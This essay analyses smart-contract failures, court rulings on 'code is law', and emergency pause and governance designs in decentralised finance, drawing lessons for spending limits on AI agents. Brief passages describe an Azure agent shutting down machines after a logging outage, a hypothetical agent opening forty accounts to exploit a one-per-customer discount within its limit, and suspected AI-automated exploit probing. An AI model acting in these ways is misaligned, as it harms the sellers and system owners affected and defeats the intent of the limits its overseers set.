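In early May 2022, about 18 billion TerraUSD were in circulation, most of it deposited in Anchor, a lending service that paid nearly 20% interest. On May 7 some large holders sold, the price slipped below $1, and others followed. Within a week Luna fell from about $80 to a tiny fraction of a cent, while the number of Luna rose from roughly 350 million to 6.5 trillion. In *Anatomy of a Run*, Liu, Makarov and Schoar (2023) estimated the loss in market value at about $50 billion and concluded that growing doubts about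 the system were a more likely cause of the run than manipulation by any single trader. The public blockchain also made the run faster, because investors could watch one another leave.

An employee approving redemptions one at a time would have found nothing wrong with any of them. Each holder gave up one TerraUSD and received an amount of Luna priced at $1, as promised. Refusing would have broken the promise that gave TerraUSD its value. The software slowed large redemptions by making them more expensive, but on May 11 Terra's co-founder, Do Kwon, backed a proposal to raise the capacity for redemptions about fourfold. Operators halted the blockchain the next day, when Luna was almost worthless.

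A review of the design before launch had a better chance. *Built to Fail* (Clements, 2021) argued months before the collapse that currencies of this type are inherently fragile because they need continuing demand to survive. Investors had apparent evidence against this, since TerraUSD had dropped below $1 in May 2021 and recovered, and Kwon credited the software. When Kwon pleaded guilty to fraud in 2025, he admitted concealing a trading firm's part in that recovery, which meant the rule had not restored the price on its own.

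### Truebit, January 2026

Truebit, a service that performs computations for Ethereum, had a contract that sold its TRU tokens and bought them back. According to BlockSec's *In-Depth Analysis* (2026), the contract was supposed to make large purchases steadily more expensive and pay sellers only a proportional share of its reserves. Anyone who bought a large amount and sold it straight back should have lost money.

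Truebit's contract stored numbers in a fixed amount of space. A number that grows too large for its space starts again from zero, which programmers call an overflow. For example, a three-digit counter would show 1,004 as 004. A very large order could overflow one step of the contract's price calculation, making the price zero or close to it. The developers had used a version of Solidity, the main language for Ethereum contracts, from before 0.8, the version that introduced overflow checks by default.

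On January 8, 2026, an attacker bought TRU from Truebit's contract for little or nothing, sold it back at the normal rate, and repeated this within a single transaction. The contract lost 8,535 ether, worth about $26 million. TRU's price fell by 99.9%, according to The Block's *Truebit's native token TRU plunges 99.9% after $26 million exploit* (2026), so people who had never dealt with the attacker lost nearly all the value of their holdings in the token.

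The contract had been in use since 2021, but Verichains' *Truebit Hack Analysis* concludes that "longevity alone does not imply security". Truebit had not published its source code, so BlockSec had to reconstruct the logic from the machine instructions on the blockchain. Rekt's *Truebit* (2026) reports that there were no published audits, although a developer known as Banteg had warned about the pricing curve in 2021. The secrecy may have protected the contract for a while by making the flaw harder to find, but it also kept away outsiders who might have reported it.

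Old contracts were becoming more popular targets, according to Weilin Li, an independent researcher quoted by The Block. Two months before the Truebit attack, a rounding error in an older version of Balancer, a trading service, cost its users more than $120 million. Security specialists told DL News that attackers now probe thousands of contracts in minutes, in patterns that suggest AI-driven automation. One specialist thought the Truebit attack was probably an example, though nobody has confirmed this.

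Even code without a programming mistake can become unsafe over time. White reports in *Assume it's cooked* that Ethereum Foundation researchers have warned users of Tornado Cash, a privacy service, to treat its underlying cryptography as insecure. The service held about $491 million at the time. Nobody can change its contracts, so the researchers could only advise people to withdraw their money.

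A clerk who saw a zero-price order for more TRU than existed would surely have stopped it. The check would have had to come before the purchase, because the attacker finished in one transaction and left no time to react. The Record's *At least $26 million in crypto stolen from Truebit platform* (2026) reports that the company afterwards warned people not to use the contract and contacted the police. A competent code review would probably have caught the mistake too, since overflow is one of the best-known programming errors.

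### Four different causes

In each case the code accepted every action and someone lost money, but the failures had different causes and need different repairs.

| Failure | Main cause | What could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| The DAO | Coding error | Updating the balance before sending the money |
| MakerDAO | Wrong assumption about the world | A minimum bid, or more time for bidders |
| Terra | Unsound design | Enough collateral to redeem every TerraUSD |
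| Truebit | Old code meeting new scrutiny | A check for overflow, or retiring the contract |

Truebit's failure could also count as a coding error. It belongs in its own category because the error had been in the code for almost five years without causing a disaster, and the code did not change on the day of the attack. MakerDAO's auctions had also worked for months, until the conditions they depended on disappeared. A good record is therefore mostly evidence that a contract can handle the conditions and attackers it has already been exposed to.

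A spending limit for an AI agent is unlikely to fail as Terra did, since it doesn't depend on people believing that a currency is worth $1. But it could easily fail as MakerDAO did. For example, if the limit converts foreign prices into dollars, a stalled exchange-rate feed could let through a payment far above the intended amount. The Azure agent failed in this way when it shut down machines after a logging service went down, because its safety checks relied on that service being available.

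### Were these just engineering mistakes?

Some engineers attribute failures like these to bad work and think they are little evidence against coded rules in general. Two months after the attack on The DAO, Krellenstein and Surana (2016) wrote in *A Smart Contract with the Devil* that none of Ethereum's problems were "inherent in smart contract technology". They blamed Ethereum for favouring popularity and rapid development over security. Both worked for Symbiont, which had a competing product, so they had a commercial reason to say this. But they were partly right, because a safer programming language can rule out whole classes of mistakes, as Solidity later did with unchecked overflows.

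Their reply works well for The DAO and Truebit, where programmers already knew the type of error and how to avoid it, and the intended rule was simple enough to write as an invariant. Buterin made similar practical proposals in June 2016, including compiler warnings about risky patterns, standard reusable components, and waiting periods before money leaves a contract. He also considered banning the kind of repeated call used against The DAO, but expected an outright ban to create new surprises for programmers.

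Better engineering would have solved only part of MakerDAO's problem. A minimum bid is easy to program once someone has thought of an auction with almost no bidders. But the minimum has to be based on a price, and the oracle that supplied prices was running late that day. Better engineers would have tested the auctions on a congested network, but they might still have missed some other condition, because careful programming alone does not reveal which conditions to test.

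For Terra, the reply fails if "engineering" means writing correct code, because a flawless program would have created the same trillions of Luna. The reply holds if engineering includes economic design, which seems fair, since critics identified the weakness in advance. But it then supports a weaker claim, that coded rules are safe when the people who wrote them understood the whole system around them. A company can come close to that understanding for a payment cap, but it will be much harder for rules about which files an agent may delete or which customers it may refuse.

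### The contracts that held

All four cases are failures, and contracts that work correctly don't get post-mortems, so these cases cannot show how often contracts fail. Collections like this also over-represent large losses, which attract journalists and security firms, while victims may never report small ones.

In 2016, Luu and colleagues tried to measure how common vulnerabilities were across a whole population of contracts. Their automated tool scanned 19,366 Ethereum contracts and found vulnerabilities in 8,833, or 46%, according to The Morning Paper's summary, *Making smart contracts smarter* (2017). The scan provides a total number of contracts, which case reports lack. But it measured vulnerabilities rather than losses, and many vulnerable contracts may have held too little money to be worth attacking. Estimating the risk of loss would require knowing how many contracts there were,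 how much money they held and for how long.

Counting survivors has its own difficulty. On January 7, 2026 Truebit's contract would have appeared in any list of contracts that had held.

The judgements about human review are weaker evidence than the accounts of what the code did, because nobody ran the same auctions or token sales with a person approving each one. A reader who already knows about the flaw easily sees that a zero price was suspicious, but a real approver would have seen it among thousands of routine requests. Tual knew about the type of flaw and had days to consider it, and he still told investors that their money was safe.

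## Court cases: whether the code sets all the rules

In the letter attributed to The DAO's attacker, the writer claimed the fund's money because the code had allowed the withdrawal. Under this argument, known as "code is law", people are entitled to do anything a smart contract lets them do, whatever its creators intended. Defendants in two later US criminal cases used versions of the argument. Judges acquitted them of wire fraud, but for much narrower reasons.

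### Mango Markets

Mango Markets was a decentralised finance (DeFi) platform. DeFi refers to lending, trading and similar services run by smart contracts. Users could borrow against their positions on the platform, and the code valued those positions at current market prices.

In October 2022 Avraham Eisenberg, a trader then in Puerto Rico, used two accounts to place opposite bets on the price of MNGO, Mango's own token. He then pushed the price up by buying MNGO on other exchanges, and borrowed against the inflated position. The law firm WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* puts the total borrowed at over $100 million, effectively everything on the platform. Prosecutors put it at about $110 million.

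Mango's rule was like that of a pawnshop that lends whatever a watch sells for elsewhere that day. A customer with a hundred cheap watches could buy a few more at an inflated price, pawn the hundred at that price and never come back. The rule accepted the market price even if the borrower had driven it up, whereas a human pawnbroker would probably have asked some questions first.

Four days later Eisenberg described the trades on Twitter as "legal open market actions". He also returned $67 million in a settlement with the organisation of token holders behind Mango, according to TRM Labs' *Federal Judge Overturns All Criminal Convictions in Mango Markets Case*.

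At Eisenberg's trial in April 2024, the defence argued that the trades were legal because Mango had allowed them. Prosecutors replied that "the more he pumped, the more he could steal", as Blockworks' *Mango Markets crypto trader seeks acquittal or new trial* reports. The jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities manipulation and wire fraud.

### Two grounds for overturning the verdict

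In May 2025 Judge Arun Subramanian threw out all three convictions on two grounds, only one of which concerned what the code allowed. Another law firm's account, Venable's *Venue Fatal in Crypto Fraud Case*, discusses the two grounds separately.

The first ground was venue, the requirement that prosecutors bring a case in a district where an essential part of the crime took place. They had chosen New York, and their links to it were a vendor with staff in Manhattan, who had helped one exchange identify the manipulation, and a Mango investor in Poughkeepsie who had tried and failed to withdraw tokens. Subramanian agreed that Eisenberg had manipulated the price, but held that neither link was an essential part of what he did. The ruling overturned the two commodities convictions but left open a trial elsewhere.

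The second ground applied only to wire fraud, which requires a false statement that matters to the transaction. Subramanian found no such statement, because Mango had "no rules, instructions, or prohibitions about borrowing". Nothing required a borrower to repay or to keep enough collateral. Users pressed a button marked "borrow", which the judge thought could just as well have said "access collateral". Prosecutors argued that pressing it implied that the collateral was really worth its price. Subramanian replied that the platform had measured the value itself, so Eisenberg had not misstated it.

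The ruling falls short of "code is law". Subramanian looked for rules outside the code, such as terms of service, but found none. A plain-English ban on manipulation might have changed the result, even though the code would have run the same way. WilmerHale also points out that what the code allowed mattered only on Mango itself. The judge assessed the purchases on other exchanges by their effect on the wider market, where Mango's code did not apply.

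Prosecutors appealed the acquittal. In a brief of December 22, 2025, they argued that Subramanian had ignored evidence and that the ruling "would unsettle traditional understandings of fraud". DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* sets out their main points:

- The ordinary meaning of "borrow" includes an intention to repay.
- Mango's user guide told borrowers to pay interest and to keep their accounts above a minimum level of health until they had repaid the loan.
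- Banks also use software to approve loans, and nobody thinks this makes it legal to defraud them.
- People controlled Mango's software and could change or pause it, as they did after Eisenberg's trades.

The user guide seems the most damaging of these, because someone had written down the intended rule where borrowers could read it. The comparison with banks is weaker, because a loan applicant normally tells the bank something, such as an income, and can lie about it, whereas Eisenberg did not have to tell Mango's code anything of the kind. The acquittal apparently still stood in November 2026, when a second judge in the same federal court compared a new case to it.

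### The Peraire-Bueno brothers

The new case concerned a form of trading specific to blockchains. Whoever arranges the transactions in a block can profit from their order, and traders call this profit maximal extractable value, or MEV. One way to earn it is to run a "sandwich bot", a program that spots a pending purchase, buys just before it and sells just after. The customer might pay $101 for something that would otherwise cost $100, and the bot's owner keeps most of the difference.

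In April 2023 Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, brothers who studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gained about $25 million in 12 seconds by exploiting several of these bots. They lured the bots with transactions set up as bait and exploited a bug in MEV-Boost, software used by most validators (the operators who add blocks to Ethereum). The bug let the brothers see the bots' trades early and substitute their own. In one example prosecutors showed at trial, a bot exchanged $2.3 million for tokens worth $8.25.

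The bots were also following fixed rules, and their owners had presumably assumed that nobody could rearrange the trades once the bots had submitted them. A human trader would not knowingly have paid $2.3 million for something worth $8.25, but 12 seconds was too short for a human to step in.

Prosecutors called the bait a deception because the brothers had made it look like a purchase and then switched it to a sale. They also pointed to false data the brothers had sent to see the trades, and argued that the two had posed as honest validators. The defence replied that the brothers had promised nothing. Their lawyer, Patrick Looby, told the judge at a later hearing that "there was nothing in the lure transactions themselves that made a promise" about the order of trades, DL News reports. The defence also argued that Ethereum's rules allow MEV, according to Steptoe, a law firm that summarised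 the case before trial.

Judge Jessica Clarke declared a mistrial on November 7, 2025, because the jury could not reach a verdict after a three-week trial and three days of deliberation, according to Bloomberg Law's *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict* (2025). Blockworks' *Crypto trials need clearer explanations of DeFi and its rules* quotes a note the jurors had sent Clarke, which said, "Some cried. Many have not slept." Within days, prosecutors asked for a new trial as early as February 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *MIT Crypto Brothers Should Face New Trial Next Year, US Says* (2025). The defence asked Clarke to acquit the brothers, and the DeFi Education Fund (2025), an advocacy group, submitted a brief in support.

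On November 16, 2026, Clarke acquitted them of all charges. The software that received the false data had never checked it, so the falsehood "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient". *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal* (Chowdhary, 2026) explains that wire fraud requires a material lie, and a lie nobody relies on cannot be material. Clarke accepted that the scheme "may have frustrated the spirit" of MEV-Boost's design. But she described Ethereum as "a trustless, highly adversarial environment" with no terms of use and none of the protections traders get on a regulated market.

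Toon (2026), in *Code is Law*, reports that lawyers in the industry welcomed the end of the "honest validator" theory. Peter Van Valkenburgh of Coin Center, a policy group, had feared that the theory would let the government "impose its own code of conduct" on validators. Clarke's decision was narrower than the article's title suggests, however. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*, she wrote that the question was only whether the evidence could support these particular convictions, not whether the conduct was "right or moral, or even whether it violated uncharged crimes".

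The brothers will not face a retrial. Their jury deadlocked, so there was no verdict for an appeal to restore. Prosecutors could appeal in Eisenberg's case because a jury had convicted him, and a successful appeal would restore that verdict.

### A contract that nobody owns

A third case concerned who, if anyone, owns a smart contract. In August 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, the privacy service whose contracts nobody can change, because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. Six of its users sued. The sanctions law lets the government block property in which a foreign person or organisation has an interest, so the users argued that the contracts were nobody's property.

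In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (November 2024), the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit agreed about the contracts that nobody could alter. Owning something normally means being able to control it and keep others from using it. The developers had permanently given up their power to change these contracts, and nobody could stop anyone, including North Korean hackers, from using them. The court therefore held that the Treasury had exceeded its authority, and said that only Congress could update the law to cover such software. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

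After *Van Loon*, it is still a crime to launder money through an unalterable contract like Tornado Cash, because the ruling concerned the code itself. But when nobody can control a contract, the authorities may find nobody they can order to stop the harm it causes. The degree of human control also mattered in Eisenberg's case, where prosecutors argued that Mango was much like any other lender because people could pause it.

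### Why judges and jurors disagreed

A jury convicted Eisenberg of fraud, but the judge, who had heard the same evidence, ruled that the jurors could not lawfully have convicted him of wire fraud. Another jury split over whether the Peraire-Buenos were guilty. Juries don't publish their reasons, and two juries are a small sample, so these cases show little about what most people would think. But Eisenberg's jurors evidently thought that something the code allowed could still be fraud.

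Judges Subramanian and Clarke also looked beyond the code, asking what other rules applied and what the defendants had actually told anyone. They acquitted because they found no applicable rule and no false statement that mattered. The disagreement with the first jury was mostly about how much an action can imply. The prosecutors argued that pressing "borrow" or acting as a validator implied a promise to behave as people in that position normally do. People rely on such promises all the time when dealing with each other, but it is much harder to say what someone has implied to a program that reads only a price.

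Part of the explanation may be that US courts have become warier of fraud cases built on implied promises, even when the promises were between people and no blockchain was involved. WilmerHale groups Eisenberg's case with that of Mark Johnson, a bank's former head of currency trading. Prosecutors said Johnson had implicitly promised a client not to drive up the price of pounds before a very large order, then drove it up. A jury convicted him in 2017, but an appeals court overturned the conviction after the Supreme Court narrowed the definition of fraud in 2023.

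### What follows for limits on AI agents

Suppose a firm lets its AI agent buy office supplies from any approved seller for up to $100 at a time. One seller gives new customers $20 off, and the agent opens forty accounts to get the discount forty times. Every purchase is within the firm's limit and the seller's website accepts every account, but the seller would still have good reason to complain. A court would probably want to know what the agent entered on the forty forms and whether the seller's terms limited each customer to one discount. The firm couldn't answer either question from its own log, because complying with a coded limit doesn't settle whether the conduct was acceptable.

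The rulings also give firms a reason to state their rules in words as well as in code. A written term will not stop an agent, which may never read it, but a court can enforce the term against the agent's owner. The owners of the sandwich bots had no such term to rely on. A company that sends an AI agent to trade in a similar market may likewise get little help from criminal law if someone tricks the agent.

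Legal liability is a poor measure of safety, though. Mango's code had the same gap, and the platform lost the same amount, whether or not Eisenberg was guilty. The court threw out two of the three convictions because of where he was when he traded, which is unrelated to how well the lending rule was designed. Criminal courts also require proof beyond reasonable doubt of a specific offence, so a defendant can be acquitted even if the system was badly flawed, or convicted even if it was fairly good. Eisenberg returned the $67 million under a settlement negotiated before any jury heard the case.

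## Emergency responses: pauses, delays and upgrades compared

Criminal trials come years after a loss, if at all. Stopping a loss while it is happening depends on what powers people kept when they released the contract, such as a pause function or a right to upgrade, and on who runs the underlying blockchain. In *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, Elem and Talmon (2026) counted 601 attacks between 2016 and 2026 in which some emergency power could in theory have helped. People used such a power in 130 of those attacks.

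People have had very different emergency powers when similar smart contracts failed, so the results can be compared, but only roughly, because the sums, attackers and years also differ. The clearest comparison is from 2025, when the same flaw affected some Balancer contracts that people could still pause and others that they could not.

### Parity, 2017: nothing anyone could do

Parity Technologies, an Ethereum software company, offered multisignature wallets that all relied on one library, a separate contract containing their shared code. Each wallet held its owners' ether but forwarded its calls to the library, so it could not pay anyone without the library. The library also had a function for naming its own owner, but Parity never named one after releasing the library on July 20, 2017.

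*Parity Multisig Wallet Bug Locks 513k ETH* (2017) gives a timeline of the events of November 6. At 2:33 pm UTC, a user called devops199 became the library's owner, and at 3:25 pm used the owner's power to delete it. Half an hour later, devops199 reported this on Parity's GitHub page. Parity warned its users at 7:51 pm. The deletion had already locked up about 513,000 ether, then worth around $150 million, so a faster warning would have changed nothing. Finance Magnates' *Parity* puts the number of users affected at 587.

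Nobody had stolen the ether, and it was still visible in the wallets. But the wallets had the library's address built in, so their owners could not switch them to a new copy. According to the law firm Proskauer, a GitHub user had spotted the problem in early August and recommended that Parity take ownership of the library. Parity could have prevented the loss with a single transaction at any time in the three months that followed.

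The only remedy left was to change Ethereum, as its users had done after the attack on The DAO. Parity's developers formally proposed restoring the library in 2018. In some ways their request was easier to grant than the earlier one, because nobody had stolen the money and it was clear who owned each wallet. Opponents still objected to making another exception, and Ethereum never adopted the proposal.

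### Compound, 2021: a correction that had to wait

Compound is a DeFi lending service that rewards its users with a token called COMP. COMP holders vote on changes to the software, and an approved change waits in a timelock before taking effect. Proposal 62 was meant to divide the rewards differently and fix an old bug. It passed by 729,781 votes to none and took effect on September 29, 2021, according to *Compound Treasury Updates, COMP Bug Fix, Dynamic Risk Parameters*, a newsletter about the project.

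The change introduced a bug that gave some users far too much COMP. People noticed within hours. That evening The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded* (2021) reported the problem and an assurance from Compound Labs, which had built the service, that customers' deposits and loans were safe. The company could not correct the code right away because a correction needed its own review, vote and delay, which would take at least seven days. Blockworks' *Leading DeFi Protocol Compound Leaked Over $100 Million in Rewards* explains that the process was meant to stop anyone from rushing malicious code through and to take the company out of the main decisions.

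A stopgap proposal would have switched off reward payments until a proper fix was ready. Its author cancelled it after the voting period because other services relied on collecting COMP. Their transactions would have failed during the pause, hurting people who had nothing to do with the mistake.

The same review and waiting period had also failed to stop Proposal 62, because nobody with the power to block it had noticed the bug. A unanimous vote like this one is weak evidence that the voters had read the code. When Blockworks asked whether decentralisation was partly to blame, Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, said it was not.

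Tally, a company that provides voting software, discussed two ways to respond faster. One, used by services such as Compound's competitor Aave, was to let a small group of key holders bypass the normal process in an emergency. The other was to keep the vote but add a fast track with a shorter delay and a higher approval threshold. Beanstalk, another DeFi service, had a similar fast track and lost its users' money through it in April 2022.

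### Beanstalk, 2022: an emergency route used by an attacker

Beanstalk issued a currency meant to trade at $1 and gave votes to people who deposited assets in Beanstalk. Most changes went through a slow process. In an emergency, according to the security firm Halborn, a two-thirds majority could put a change into effect after 24 hours.

On April 17, 2022, an attacker obtained that majority with a flash loan, which a borrower takes out and repays within a single transaction. Lenders ask for no collateral on these loans because the whole transaction fails if the borrower doesn't repay. The attacker held the votes only for a moment, but Beanstalk's code counted them, and the attacker used them to pass a proposal that handed over the deposits. Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022) puts the theft at about $77 million in users' assets. Halborn puts the project's total loss at $181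 million, much more than the attacker kept.

The code enforced both conditions of the emergency route. But the 24 hours ran from the proposal, not from the vote, so the waiting period was over before anyone could see the majority. The threshold also measured votes at a single instant, although the designers had presumably wanted lasting support from people with a stake in the project. According to The Paypers, the project's leaders admitted that their method of counting votes could not resist flash loans. A security firm had audited the contracts before the developers added this weakness.

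Beanstalk's developers had another emergency power, which they used to switch off voting and pause the service as soon as they heard of the attack. The money was already gone, because the theft took a single transaction and left no time to pause. The community's power to act quickly had made the theft possible.

The attacker's proposals had been public for a day, and a reader who understood the code could have raised the alarm, but this seems to have been too much to expect. After someone captured the voting system of Tornado Cash with a malicious proposal in May 2023, an expert told Fortune (2023) that the industry still had no regular practice of auditing proposals. That attacker took about $1 million but couldn't reach users' deposits, which were in contracts that nobody can change. This is an advantage of permanent code that is easy to miss after reading about Parity, since nobody can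 misuse the power to change a contract if no one has it.

### Balancer, 2025: one flaw and two pause periods

On Balancer, some users deposit tokens in pools and others trade against those pools. When a calculation produces a fraction of the smallest unit, the code has to round it up or down, and the safe direction is whichever favours the pool. In one type of pool, the code could round against the pool instead. Each error was tiny, but on November 3, 2025 attackers combined enough of them to take more than $100 million on nine blockchains, according to Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025).

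Two versions of these pools contained the flaw. Version 5, from July 2023, had a pause function that expired after six months, while version 6, from early 2024, had one that would last four years. Balancer lengthened the period because it had found another serious flaw in more than 100 pools in 2023. Blockworks' *‘Critical vulnerability’ reported in Balancer v2 pools* reported that Balancer had protected about 80% of them and was urging users to withdraw from the rest. Attackers later robbed some of the pools. *Payload PR*, the forum proposal that brought version 6 into use, argued that a pause function on every pool would have prevented all those losses.

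The proposal also included a plan to stop anyone from creating new version 5 pools. It could not give existing pools a longer pause period, and users kept money in them. If version 5 had started with a four-year pause period, the pause function would have worked until July 2027.

The first alert came at 7:46 am UTC. Rekt's *Balancer* reports that within 20 minutes an automatic system run by Hypernative, a security company, had triggered on every affected network. A minute later, all the version 6 pools that could still be paused had been. Meanwhile, the attacker attacked the version 5 pools one after another. Payment Expert (2025) quotes Balancer's statement that "any pools that could be paused have been paused". ForkLog, summarising Balancer's preliminary report, also puts the main damage in version 5.

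People who lacked a pause function found other ways to rescue money, some of them drastic.

| Response | Who acted | Amount saved |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing version 6 pools | Hypernative's automatic system | $19.3 million |
| Destroying stolen tokens and reissuing them | StakeWise's emergency council | About $20 million |
| Taking money before the attackers could | Independent hackers | $3.9 million |
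| Emptying pools that were still intact | Balancer and Certora, a security firm | $4.1 million |

StakeWise issues tokens that represent deposits of ether and other coins, and the attackers had stolen some of them. Seven parties shared a wallet that could destroy StakeWise's tokens in one account and create new ones in another. AMBCrypto's *Balancer recovers $45.7M after $121M hack* reports that the group used this power 90 minutes after the attack began and recovered all the stolen tokens of one kind and 73.5% of the other. Elem and Talmon write that StakeWise's team afterwards started a vote to give up the power.

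The independent hackers worked under an agreement that Balancer had adopted in advance. Xeonus and 0xDanko, in *[BIP-892] Distribution of Rescued Funds from Balancer v2 November 3rd 2025 Attacks*, explain that under this agreement rescuers must return everything, and then receive 10% as a reward if they identify themselves. By the time of the last operation in the table, more than a week after the attack, the flaw was public and nobody could pause the pools, so Balancer and Certora had to remove the money before a thief did.

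Several blockchains intervened too. Berachain's operators halted their network about two hours after the attack started, stopping everyone's transactions. Sonic froze the accounts it suspected, but 78.5% of the money there still got out because the freeze blocked direct transfers and left another way of authorising payments open. Emergency powers are also written in code, so they can have the gaps Schneider warned about.

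Balancer's attackers apparently kept about $94.7 million, nearly the same as the $94.8 million that Elem and Talmon cite from Balancer's final post-mortem. AMBCrypto's summary of the post-mortem puts the figure at $75.4 million, which is the $121.1 million stolen minus the $45.7 million "protected or recovered". But the $45.7 million includes the $19.3 million in the paused pools, which apparently never left them.

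The pause also can't be credited with the whole difference between the two versions. The attackers may have started with version 5 because more money was there. Pausing the version 5 pools at the same moment would have come about 20 minutes after the first alert, too late to protect the money already taken. It would almost certainly have saved some of the rest, since the attackers were still working through those pools.

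### Sui, 2025: a vote on stolen money

On May 22, 2025, an attacker took about $223 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. CryptoSlate's *Sui community approves release of $162M in tokens frozen during Cetus hack* reports that about $61 million of it had moved to Ethereum before Sui's validators began to refuse transactions from the attacker's two accounts. This froze the remaining $162 million, but the attacker still held the keys and the validators could not return the money.

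Returning the money meant changing Sui's software, and Cetus asked for a vote. Sui Foundation's *Response to the Cetus Incident* (2025) sets out the rules. Each validator's vote was weighted by the number of coins that holders had entrusted to it. Validators with more than half of these coins had to take part. The Foundation left out its own coins to stay neutral, since it was also lending Cetus money to compensate customers. Holders who disagreed with their validator could move their coins to another one. Voting opened on May 27 and closed two days later, after validators with 90.9% of the coins had voted yes.

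The change let a named address act as the attacker's accounts for only two transactions, both specified in advance. The money went to a wallet that required four of six signatures, with Cetus, the Foundation and a security firm holding two keys each.

Jakobson's *Sui Validators Vote to Restore $162 Million to Hacked Cetus Users* compares the Sui validators' response with The DAO's hard fork. The DAO's 28-day lock had given people time to argue. On Sui, a delay of a few hours would probably have let the attacker move the rest of the stolen funds, so the validators froze them first and asked for approval afterwards. The decision came seven days after the theft, compared with 33 days for The DAO.

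Sui's users now know that validators can take money from any account if enough of them agree. This may reassure future theft victims, but it should worry anyone a government or a hostile majority wants to punish. Other blockchains have similar powers. Elem and Talmon cite a scan of 166 networks by the exchange Bybit, which found functions for freezing funds in 16 and concluded that another 19 could add them with small changes. VeChain, one of the 16, objected that its users had voted for its blocklist and that no single administrator could use it. Whether one administrator can act alone might matter little to people whose accounts are frozen, but it affects how easily one bribed or careless person could misuse the power.

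### Why no single delay works

Compound was too slow to change its code, while Beanstalk let changes through too quickly. Suppose a lending contract holds $100 million and a bug leaks $5 million a day. With a one-hour delay before a fix takes effect, the contract would lose about $200,000 more, compared with $35 million for a seven-day delay.

Suppose instead that the code is fine but someone has gained control of the vote and passed a change that gives them every deposit. Hardly anyone will notice within a one-hour delay, but seven days gives most depositors time to take their money out. The timelock delays this change and the repair equally, because both are properly approved and only a reader who understands them can tell which is the repair.

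Designers can partly avoid this problem by separating the power to stop a contract from the power to change it. Stops can then take effect quickly, since a mistaken one usually does limited harm, while changes, which can do any amount of harm, still go through a delay. Compound used one process for both, so turning the rewards off took as long as rewriting them.

Elem and Talmon offer a formula for choosing between arrangements. For each one, the expected cost is

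C + Σ p(h) × (T × D(h) + B),

where C is the standing cost of having the power at all, since users trust the service less. The sum runs over the types of attack h. For each of them, p(h) is its probability and D(h) the amount it takes per minute, while T is the number of minutes people need to stop it and B is the disruption that stopping causes.

The formula needs at least one correction, because an attack cannot take more than the contract holds. Suppose a contract holds $50 million, an attack would take $1 million a minute, and the chance of an attack is 10% a year. Key holders who act in 30 minutes save $20 million, so their power is worth $2 million a year before subtracting its costs. A council that needs 75 minutes saves nothing, because the contract is empty after 50 minutes. The council protects no more money than a month-long vote would, and users still have to trust its members.

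In the same example, if the key holders could move the $50 million as well as pause the contract, a 4% yearly chance that someone steals their keys would cost $2 million a year on average and cancel the benefit. If they could only pause it, a thief with the keys could stop the service but could not take the money.

### How designers limit the power

Balancer's developers used this last idea when they launched version 2 of their service. Balancer's *Emergency Pause* describes a key shared by a few people in different time zones, in case the main group of signers was too slow. The key could pause the system but could not control users' money, and it worked for only three months.

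A pause can still do harm. *Payload PR* warns that outsiders might coerce Balancer into pausing its pools and never restarting them, which would end trading but not withdrawals. In other services, even a short pause could hurt borrowers, who may lose their collateral when the service restarts if they couldn't add to it while prices fell. Aave's emergency administrators can therefore pause a single market, and other services can stop forced sales while still accepting repayments.

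An expiry date on the power to pause a contract protects users if that power later falls into the wrong hands. Balancer's *Vault Constants (defined in code)* explains that the power must expire because nobody can predict how the service's governance will evolve. The right date is hard to choose, and the developers now call their first estimate "hopelessly naive in retrospect". They had expected any serious flaw to appear within three months, but one took more than two years. In the third version, the power lasts four years. If the main contract is still paused when that period ends, it can stay paused for up to six more months to allow time for a repair. Users can always withdraw during a pause, even if whoever controls the service objects.

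Elem and Talmon suggest tying expiry to evidence instead of a date. The power would end only after, for example, formal verification or a long period in which rewards for reporting bugs had produced no serious finding. This is sensible, but somebody would have to judge whether the evidence was good enough. A long period without trouble may not be enough, since Truebit's contract went almost five years before its disaster.

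Lido, a service for depositing ether to help run the network, also limits each pause to a fixed time. A committee can pause a fixed list of contracts, and its right to do so expires if unused. Lido acknowledges that its voters may need longer than the pause to reach and carry out a decision. Another Lido design, a circuit breaker, lets administrators adjust the length of a pause within limits that nobody can change.

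Councils guard against a single bad or careless member, but a high threshold slows the response. Suppose each of seven members has a 70% chance of answering an alert within half an hour, independently of the others. A council that needs four signatures can then act in time in 87% of emergencies, while one that needs six can do so in only 33%. At Liqwid, another lending service, one person on the core team can stop part of the system within 5 to 15 minutes, and a separate group with a threshold of four holds a second pause power.

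It also helps if someone can overrule the council. Balancer's *Emergency subDAO* describes a small group that may shut down or pause pools, and that a second body can override on critical parts of the system. MakerDAO's successor went further and removed its emergency shutdown. Elem and Talmon attribute the removal to the risk that someone would trigger the shutdown maliciously and the enormous work of winding everything up.

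Automatic circuit breakers can act without waiting for a person. Balancer's worked well, and Hypernative soon asked for the same power over version 3 in a proposal on Goverland. The company sells this service, so it had an interest in presenting the result favourably. Hypernative's system still needed up to 20 minutes, while the theft from Truebit took one transaction.

A newer method checks each transaction before it happens. Developers write down conditions that must never occur, and the operator that orders the network's transactions simulates each transaction and drops any that would cause one. Linea, a network built on top of Ethereum, adopted such a system in January 2026. Elem and Talmon say that it produces no false alarms "by construction", but that is true only in the sense that it blocks exactly what the developers wrote down. If a condition is too broad, the system will block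 honest customers. If none covers rounding, it may let through another attack like the one on Balancer. The fastest kind of emergency response is therefore another coded rule, and it depends on the foresight of whoever wrote it.

### How well intervention has worked

Elem and Talmon verified the timing and results of 52 interventions, which they grouped by who had the authority to act.

| Who had the authority | Cases | Typical time to contain the attack | Average success |
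|---|---|---|---|
| Key holders | 38 | About 30 minutes | 38.0% |
| Council or committee | 9 | 60 to 90 minutes | 54.4% |
| Vote or community decision | 5 | Days to weeks | 87.8% |

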